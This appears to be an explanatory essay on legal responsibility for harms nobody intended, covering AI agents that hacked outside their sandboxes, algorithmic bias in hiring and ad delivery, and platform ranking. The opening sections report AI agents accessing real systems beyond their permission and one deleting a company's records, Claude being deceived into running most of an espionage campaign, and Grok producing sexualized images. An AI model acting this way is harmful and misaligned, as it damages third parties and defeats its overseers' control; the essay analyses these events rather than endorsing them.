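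On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, lifted the order. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity and receives instructions in return, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read this to mean a person, citing a definition that includes companies. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog.

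ZwillGen, a law firm, takes the ruling to mean that an AI agent can't intentionally access a computer. If so, what Mythos 5 believed can't by itself satisfy the Act, because the intent has to come from a person or a company.

The ruling might still help a prosecutor prove the element of access against OpenAI. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked for the shopping, but OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. If the user is the one who accesses the computer, then OpenAI accessed it. But unlike Perplexity's customers, who had chosen to visit Amazon, nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to visit Hugging Face.

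The judges also left room for other results, noting that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog about AI lawsuits). Cooley adds that the outcome could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with the victim's servers. The agents that entered Hugging Face were far more autonomous than a shopping assistant. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon's claim under the Act was unlikely to succeed, and left open claims for breach of contract or negligence.

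### If an employee had done it

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment". Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

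Ohm and Bailey may both be right. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face, a court could have attributed the employee's intent to OpenAI, but an agent may have no intent in law. Ohm's comparison is a good argument that the law should cover such conduct, while Bailey was talking about what a prosecutor could prove now. Ohm accepted at the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair business practices could already be used against them.

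His comparison also gives different answers for different incidents. An employee in the position of Opus 4.7 would have known that the company was real, attacked it without asking whether she was allowed to, and deleted its records. She would be in serious legal trouble. An employee in the position of the early Opus 4.6 would have had her boss's assurance that she had no internet access, and would have tried eight times to give up. Few prosecutors would charge her, though they would probably want to question her boss.

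Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that AI companies now know what their agents can do, and that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know. This is persuasive about the general danger, but a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside Hugging Face at that moment. The general knowledge is better evidence of recklessness, and the Act doesn't punish reckless access. It would count for more in a negligence suit, especially in California, where AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI's autonomy.

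### When somebody orders the attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of decisions in each attack. The attackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing the defences of the firm's clients.

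As in the 2026 tests, people gave Claude a false description of its situation, and it attacked real systems while apparently treating the attacks as legitimate work. But the spies chose their victims, knew they had no permission and lied to Claude to get its help, whereas Anthropic believed what it told its models.

Every element of the CFAA is easy to prove against the spies. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, they were the users, so they accessed the computers. The main obstacle to prosecuting them is that the United States probably cannot arrest them.

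A spy who loses access will probably try again, as will a fraudster whose first victim hangs up. By contrast, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of a problem, and notified the companies it could reach.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA to cover AI companies whose agents hack. The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the main provisions of their AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, but did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

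The standard for operators is odd because it combines knowledge with recklessness, which criminal law treats as separate levels of fault. Roll Call reports that Hawley summarized it more simply, as making users liable for "reckless deployment". The exact wording could decide a case like OpenAI's. If an operator must know that its agent will cause damage, OpenAI can argue that it expected the sandbox to hold. If reckless deployment is enough, prosecutors have a strong case, because OpenAI switched off the safeguards while leaving a link to the outside.

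Hawley described developers as liable for reckless design, but the standard 葉 reports is closer to negligence. Developers could hardly deny knowing that their agents can hack, since they test for it. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which a court could decide with the Hand formula.

This standard would apply whether or not anyone intended the attack. If its safeguards were unreasonably weak, Anthropic could be liable both for the 2025 espionage, even though the spies deceived it, and for the break-ins during the 2026 tests, which nobody wanted. That makes sense for compensation, because the same safeguard may prevent both kinds of harm. The standard is harder to defend as a basis for prison, which Murphy has said executives might face.

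Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A neutral version of the developer's standard would cover anyone who carelessly releases software that can break into computers. That could include some of the security researchers whom Bailey helped protect from prosecution when he was at the Justice Department.

Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill by 1 October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

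## How does discrimination law treat bias that nobody intended?

American law gives people two ways to challenge discrimination. In a disparate treatment claim, they argue that someone decided against them because of a trait such as race or sex. In a disparate impact claim, they argue that a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than another without good reason, regardless of what its maker intended.

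### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Massachusetts once gave military veterans lifelong priority for state jobs. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, so the law kept many women out of the better posts. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score in one examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. The legislators must have foreseen its effect on women, but the Court held that the Constitution's equal protection clause forbids only a choice made at least partly "because of" such an effect, not one made "in spite of" it.

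The rule in *Feeney* is more lenient than the law of murder. Under *Feeney*, a legislature that knows a law will shut women out has not discriminated unless it wanted to shut them out. In the law of murder, a fleet manager who knowingly has his van run over a cyclist to save time is as guilty as one who does it out of hatred.

Employment law is broader, since it can prohibit treating someone differently because of her sex even when the employer doesn't want to hurt her. The Los Angeles water department took 14.84 per cent more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, since women live longer on average. The department bore women no ill will and its arithmetic was sound, but the Supreme Court held in 1978 that it had broken Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work. By the same reasoning, hiring software that marks women down because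 of their sex can involve disparate treatment even if its only objective is to predict sales.

Removing sex from the software's inputs may not remove the bias, because the software can use other data that vary with sex. Disparate impact claims cover that situation. They go back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In that state, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the company lost in the Supreme Court because it couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

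### An impact claim, step by step

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply to a company, and its software passes 250 of the men and 105 of the women to interviews. The pass rates are 50 and 35 per cent, so women pass at 70 per cent of the men's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, which they adopted in 1978.

The rule is only a rough guide. If 20 men and 20 women had applied and the software had passed ten men and seven women, the ratio would again be 70 per cent, but passing one more woman would have raised it to 80. Courts therefore also consider whether chance could explain the gap. With 800 applicants, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times.

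Once the women have shown that a particular practice causes the gap, the company must prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Say the software marks down anyone with a break in employment, and the company shows that past employees with such breaks tended to leave sooner. The women can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the company's needs with less effect on them and the company refuses to adopt it. Their expert might rerun the software without the data on breaks and find that it predicts departures just as well and passes 45 per cent of women.

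This last step works like the removal test. An indifferent company has no preference between two equally good versions of its software, and the law requires it to choose the less harmful one. The ranker's weight on harm, *w*, would only need to be slightly below zero to meet this requirement, whereas the Hand formula for negligence requires a *w* of −1.

Intent still affects what the women can win. Under Title VII, if they win an impact claim, they can receive back pay and a court order to change the practice. They can receive damages for distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and the two combined are capped at $300,000 per person at the largest employers.

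### Who sees the advertisement?

Some discrimination in online advertising is deliberate. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) recounts how ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook in 2016 that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". In 2019, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by keeping Facebook job ads from women or older workers. If an employer chose to show an ad only to men, that choice explains why a woman didn't see it, and no statistics are needed.

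Meta, Facebook's owner, has since removed that box for housing, job and finance ads. But advertisers only choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software then selects which of those people see it.

Ali and colleagues tested the software's role by running ads for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. The ads all faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition alone can't explain the differences.

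They also made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still showed the "male" squares to more men. That suggests its software had classified the pictures automatically and predicted who would be interested, rather than learning from viewers' clicks on the ad.

An auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a complete exclusion. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula for ranking the ads that compete for a user's attention:

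total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Suppose an employer bids 10 cents a click for a job ad, and the software predicts that 3 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 0.3 cents for each man who sees it and 0.1 cents for each woman. If a rival ad is worth 0.2 cents for everyone, every man will see the job ad and every woman will see the rival ad, including the women who would have clicked on the job ad.

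Ads can reach fewer women than men even when women are more interested in them. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was aimed at both sexes. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. The gap was unrelated to measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country.

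Price explained it better, because advertisers pay more to reach women, particularly younger ones. Data from an online retailer suggested that they do so because women who click on ads are more likely to buy something. Software that chose the cheapest viewers therefore showed the careers ad to more men than women. The careers website wanted to reach women, Facebook's software was saving it money, and the retailers who outbid it were only trying to sell things. Nobody involved appears to have acted because they wanted to keep women out of science.

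Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the bias by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ad because federal law doesn't allow employment ads aimed at only one sex. The rule against deliberate exclusion therefore kept them from correcting exclusion that nobody intended. They also point out that publishing the code wouldn't have exposed the problem, since a regulator would have found only an instruction to keep costs down.

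Unequal ad delivery isn't necessarily unlawful. Ali and colleagues call it "skew" and don't claim that a mostly female audience for a cosmetics ad is wrong. They also tested only their own ads, though similar ads from real employers would probably be delivered in much the same way.

### The Meta housing case

In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over its delivery of housing ads. The department alleged disparate treatment because Meta had designed algorithms that relied on traits such as race and sex, and disparate impact because of the algorithms' results, according to the announcement reprinted by SM Corridor News. Meta settled, paying $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreeing to build a "variance reduction system", according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. In 2023, the department announced that court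 oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

Meta's system compares the makeup of the audience that sees a housing ad with that of the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but women receive 60 per cent of the showings, the variance is 10 per cent. Of the ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep 91.7 per cent at or below 10 per cent variance by sex, and 81 per cent at or below that level by race.

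Imana and colleagues tested the system on 36 pairs of ads, running one ad in each pair with it and one without. In all 18 tests on race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. But ads under the system also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less under the system, so delivery became more equal partly because fewer people were shown the ad.

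The settlement measured fairness by a proxy that Meta could satisfy without giving more people a chance at a home. The measure counted showings rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman counted as perfectly balanced. It also gave every ad equal weight, however many times it was shown. In a sample of political ads, the 19 per cent shown most often accounted for 79 per cent of all showings, so Meta could in principle meet the target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't allege that it did so. An alternative they tested, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost.

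Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, where it had less effect. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of the people who saw the hair-product ad were Black. Labelling it as a housing ad reduced that share to about 43 or 44 per cent, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to between 55 and 60 per cent.

The extension left out education. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) tested ads for real schools and found racial discrimination in how Meta delivered them. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, then sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let the case proceed in July 2025. A judge assumes the allegations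 are true at that stage, and nobody has yet proved them.

Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the judge accepted that the Equal Rights Center had adequately alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Brody used to lead the legal team that developed the case. Meta's defence is that it shows people relevant ads. Brody responds with a 1950 ruling on segregated railway dining cars, in which the Supreme Court held that low average demand from Black passengers was no reason to refuse service to one of them. The suit also alleges that Meta misled users about how it chooses their ads. The consumer protection provisions at issue cover unintentionally misleading statements, so that claim could succeed without proof that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

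### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would end disparate impact coverage under the federal fair lending law. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

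An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims, so rejected applicants and tenants can still sue. The December repeal removes more protection. Since 2001, private individuals have had no right to sue over disparate impact under the law that covers recipients of federal money, so they depend on the government to enforce it.

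The federal retreat matters even where people can sue. A woman rejected by hiring software sees only her own rejection. To show a pattern, she needs data on hundreds of other applicants, which a federal agency can demand from the employer far more easily than she can.

### Texas and Colorado

States have taken different approaches to AI. The table compares Texas's act with Colorado's original act and its replacement.

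| Act | Status | Main duty | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, House Bill 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not to develop or deploy AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Yes |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 | Passed in 2024, replaced before it took effect | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notices, explanations and human review | Depends on older discrimination laws |

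Under the Texas act, disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent. Suppose the company that marks down career breaks learns that its software rejects too many women, but keeps using it because changing it would be a nuisance. The company has probably complied with the act, since it acted in spite of the effect on women, not because of it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, but the rejected women could still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII or Texas's own employment law, which the act leaves in place.

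Colorado's 2024 act would have required the same company to assess its software for discrimination before using it and to maintain a risk management programme. Businesses objected, legislators delayed the act, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court with the Justice Department's support. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

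Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, homes, loans and insurance. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct factual errors in their data and, where commercially reasonable, get a review by someone with authority to change the decision. The act excludes advertising, so it doesn't cover the delivery of job or college ads.

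These rights help someone whom the software has confused with a bankrupt person of the same name. They are less useful against bias that nobody intended. A woman might learn that her career break counted against her, but she would not learn that the software passes women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. A reviewer who sees one file at a time could approve each rejection in good faith.

The replacement still gives companies some reason to test. It provides that developers and deployers can both be liable under existing state discrimination laws, divides responsibility by relative fault, and voids contracts that would shift one party's liability to the other. Goodwin expects companies to keep doing many of the assessments that the act no longer requires, to show they took care. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override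 even this version, because liability could push developers to alter accurate results (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law calls unintended bias indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one sex, ethnic origin or other protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers practices that "would" disadvantage a group, so a claimant doesn't always have to wait for hiring figures to prove discrimination.

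A Bulgarian case shows how the test works. An electricity company, CHEZ, placed meters six or seven metres up its poles in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice accepted the company's stated aim of preventing tampering as legitimate, but held that the practice could be justified only if no less harmful method would work and the disadvantage to residents wasn't excessive. The second condition goes further than the usual American test, because a company could lose even if no less harmful method existed, when its gain was small and the harm to residents was large.

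European law also has gaps. Its protection against sex discrimination in goods and services excludes the content of advertising, although separate rules cover access to jobs. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in a nonbinding decision that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users.

### Intent or effects?

Supporters of an intent rule value certainty. An employer knows whether it is trying to exclude women, but may not know whether its software will produce a suspicious ratio next year. If the employer checks 20 comparisons between groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the software is fair.

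They also fear quotas. The company with 300 female applicants could reach the four-fifths threshold by passing 15 more women because they are women, but that would itself be disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, faced a similar dilemma when white firefighters did much better than Black ones on its promotion exams. The city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that doing so unlawfully discriminated against those who had passed. Executive Order 14281 is based on the same concern.

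The fear is reasonable if courts look only at the ratio, but less so if they take the later steps seriously, because a company can keep software that it needs if nobody can find a good substitute. Dropping the data on career breaks changes the rule for everyone without reserving places for women.

Cost is a stronger objection to some remedies than to others. Meta's system made housing ads more expensive, but the alternative that Imana and colleagues tested was cheaper and reached more people. The Federal Trade Commission's concern about accuracy would likewise apply only to remedies that made predictions worse.

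One argument for an effects rule is that motives are easy to hide. A manager who wants fewer women can tell the software to penalize career breaks and say he cares only about staff turnover. An effects rule would make him liable without proof of his motive. Another argument is that a woman who never sees an ad for an engineering job loses the same opportunity whether a bigot or an ad auction kept it from her, even if people feel less outrage about the auction.

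The strongest argument against requiring intent is that companies, unlike applicants, can test their software. Ali and colleagues found large differences in ad delivery with a budget of just over $8,500 and no access to Facebook's internal data. Facebook could have run the same tests far more easily. An intent rule gives a company little reason to run them, since the company isn't liable unless it meant to discriminate.

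An effects rule can discourage testing too, because a company that measures its own bias creates evidence for people who sue it. One solution is Connecticut's 2026 act on AI in employment, which lets courts count anti-bias testing in an employer's favour but doesn't let employers use the software as an excuse for discrimination.

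## How do platforms treat abusive users, and how do they treat their own ranking systems?

Under discrimination law, courts can judge an employer by its intentions or by the effects of its software, and social media companies face a similar choice. They often judge users by their apparent intentions and punish them by removing posts or accounts. A ranking system has no intentions, so when it spreads harmful posts, the company decides whether to adjust it, usually after measuring how much the change would reduce clicks and viewing time.

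### Inferring intent from behaviour

Moderators can rarely question the person behind an account, so they look at what the account does. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the company's current rule on deceptive networks, defines "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as an operation that relies on false identities and uses adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The rule applies regardless of content, so fifty fake accounts posing as local mothers break it even if they post only true claims that a real mother could make under her own name.

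An earlier version of Meta's policy also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has dropped that condition, so its investigators still have to show deception but not a political aim. Deception is easier to show because it leaves traces, such as accounts that share a device, use stolen photographs or post identical text within seconds of each other.

Each of these signals also catches innocent people. Suppose a million accounts post about an election, and a propaganda team runs 1,000 of them. 90 per cent of the team's accounts post identical text, but so do 1 per cent of genuine users, perhaps because they copied a slogan from the same newsletter. Flagging identical text therefore catches 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. If investigators also require a second, unrelated signal with the same accuracy, they catch 810 fake accounts and only about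 100 genuine ones, but a careful team can then escape by avoiding either signal. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) that there are grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

Companies decide how sure they must be before acting against a user partly on commercial grounds. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95 per cent certain that they were committing fraud, and charged likely fraudsters below that threshold higher prices. If the software's estimates are right, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers it rates 90 per cent likely to be fraudsters are committing fraud and can go on advertising. Meta said that the internal documents behind the report gave a selective view.

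### Condemnation, satire and harassment

The same words can be an attack in one post and a complaint about the attack in another. Meta's *Policies* therefore distinguish content the company always forbids from content it can judge only with more information or context. Under its rules on hateful conduct, people can repeat a slur to condemn or report it, but Meta expects them to make that purpose clear and may remove the post if they don't. Doubt about intent can therefore count against the speaker, whereas in a criminal trial it helps the defendant.

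In 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of a sweating man with a Turkish flag for a face, trying to choose between two buttons. One button was labeled with the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians had deserved it. Facebook removed the cartoon. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals, reversed the decision in 2021 because the user was mocking those views. It also told Facebook to add its exception for satire to its public rules, which the company did.

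Software makes cruder mistakes. In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained *kalar*, a Burmese word that many people use as a slur against Muslims. The same syllables occur in the name of a common pea, and users complained that Facebook had removed posts about food and posts criticizing the slur.

Harassment is also difficult, because friends insult each other for fun. For some insults, Meta acts only if the target reports the post herself. Her report is evidence of how she took the insult rather than of what the sender meant. Intent also becomes less useful when many people join in. If 500 strangers each send a politician one rude reply, each may have meant little harm, but she still receives 500 insults. Meta has a separate rule against mass harassment of people at heightened risk of harm offline.

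Platforms remove sexual images of children regardless of who posts them or why. In 2021 Facebook reviewed 150 accounts that it had reported for sharing such material, and estimated that more than 75 per cent of the users had no malicious intent and had shared the images out of outrage or as a bad joke. A rule that required malice would have left most of those images online, even though the sharing harms the child whatever the motive. A sensible platform removes the image in every case, and considers motive when deciding what to do about the account.

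### Removing a post or changing the feed

Platforms have different tools for users and for ranking.

| Tool | What it changes | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | One post | Reviewers, or software applying written rules |
| Ban | An account or a network | Reviewers, or investigators for large networks |
| Demotion | The scores of one kind of post | Policy staff choose the kind, and software finds the posts |
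| Changed weights | The scores of all posts | Product managers and engineers, with executives settling disputes |
| Friction | How easily people can share or keep scrolling | Product managers and designers |

Suppose a feed ranks posts by adding the predicted chance of a like to five times the predicted chance of a reply. A calm post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20. An insulting post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34, so it appears first. The engineers gave replies more weight because they used them as a proxy for good conversation, not because they wanted to promote insults.

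The company could halve the scores of insults, which would lower this one to 0.17. But its software would have to recognize insults, and it would make the same mistakes with satire that moderators make. Or the company could cut the weight on replies from five to one. The calm post would then rank higher, at 0.12 to 0.10, and nobody would have to judge what either author meant.

Facebook has used weights of this kind. From 2017 it counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It reduced the weight on the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. The Wall Street Journal reported that when staff proposed a wider change to the ranking in 2020, a colleague told them that Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't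 approve it if it materially reduced interactions between users. Under that condition, harm could still influence the ranking, but only where reducing it had little effect on interactions.

Measures that slow sharing don't depend on the user's intent either. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding an already much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time. The limit slowed both propagandists and well-meaning users, and the number of much-forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent.

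The people affected also have different rights. In the EU, a platform must usually give its reasons when it removes or demotes a user's post, and the user can appeal. In late November 2026, Meta promised to make reporting and appeals easier, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A teenager whose feed fills up with dieting clips has no decision like this to appeal. The largest platforms in the EU must offer her a feed that doesn't use her personal profile, but she has to realize that her current feed is the problem before she can ask for a different one.

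### What happens when researchers change the ranking?

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 users would see under each system, and asked the users about them. Of the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices overall, but not its choice of political tweets.

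The software also changed whose tweets people saw. Across the study, Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times under engagement ranking than in chronological order, while tweets from the news agency Reuters appeared 518 fewer times. The drop for Reuters could easily be a side effect of ranking by engagement, since plain news reports attract few replies. The increase for Musk may have been deliberate, because the newsletter Platformer reported that same month that Twitter's engineers had raised the scores of his tweets after he complained about his reach.

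This experiment shows what engagement ranking selects, but not how it affects people over time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested that effect for one kind of content. For ten days, 1,256 volunteers used X (formerly Twitter) with a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension showed some volunteers more of these posts and others fewer.

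In the version *Science* published in 2025, volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Seeing more of the posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away. Two points is a small change, but it took only ten days. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, so X could presumably have run the same test on its own feed.

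Larger experiments have found no such effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, in a study that included more than 23,000 people on Facebook alone. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform. They saw about half as much uncivil content, but about two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party didn't change measurably. A second experiment removed reshared posts, which left people knowing less about the news but no less polarized. A third reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on attitudes.

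These null results count against the idea that engagement ranking quickly makes people hate each other, but they don't rule out smaller or slower effects. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only one. Critics also pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison had less misinformation than usual. And each experiment changed what a few thousand people read, while everyone else kept writing for the old ranking. If engagement ranking does harm mainly by encouraging politicians and publishers to be nastier, these experiments couldn't detect that harm.

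An experiment on X suggests another explanation. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the engagement-ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it didn't move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party. Facebook's users had spent years with its ranking before researchers turned it off in 2020, so the lack of any change then doesn't prove that the ranking had never affected them.

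All these studies measured the political attitudes of adults. They can't show whether a video feed gives teenagers eating disorders.

### Myanmar, 2017

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Most internet users in Myanmar went online mainly through Facebook, where hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years.

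Much of the hatred came from deliberate propagandists. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 soldiers had worked on a secret campaign, building up fan pages for pop stars and models and then using them to spread propaganda. Facebook had few people who could have noticed, since only two of the people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 spoke Burmese, according to Reuters.

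Three investigations studied Facebook's part in the violence, and each focused on a different failure. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that the platform had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It called for an independent inquiry into how far Facebook posts had led to violence. A review that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, also published in 2018, treated the problem mainly as abuse by users and recommended stricter enforcement. Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

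Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses and owed the Rohingya compensation. Amnesty had internal documents that were not available in 2018. One from 2020 discussed a video featuring Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim preaching. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from Facebook playing it automatically after another video. This is good evidence of what the software could do, but it doesn't measure what the software did in 2017, and nobody seems to have published a figure that does.

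Even with perfect data, responsibility would be hard to divide. Suppose propagandists write 100 posts that would each reach 1,000 people without help, and the ranking multiplies their reach by five, so the posts get 500,000 views instead of 100,000. Removing the propagandists would prevent all 500,000 views, and removing the ranking's boost would prevent 400,000. The two figures add up to more than the total because most of the views needed both causes, so neither Facebook nor the army can excuse its own part by pointing to the other's.

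Removing accounts and changing the ranking system also address different problems. In August 2018 Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the army, which almost 12 million people had followed, but its ranking system could still promote similar posts by ordinary users. A better ranking system would have limited the spread of those posts as well as the army's, but the army would have kept its followers.

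### Grok's sexualized images

In late 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress the person. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

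The users who prompted Grok to make sexual deepfakes chose their victims, so this was deliberate targeting, and X's first response treated it only as that. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

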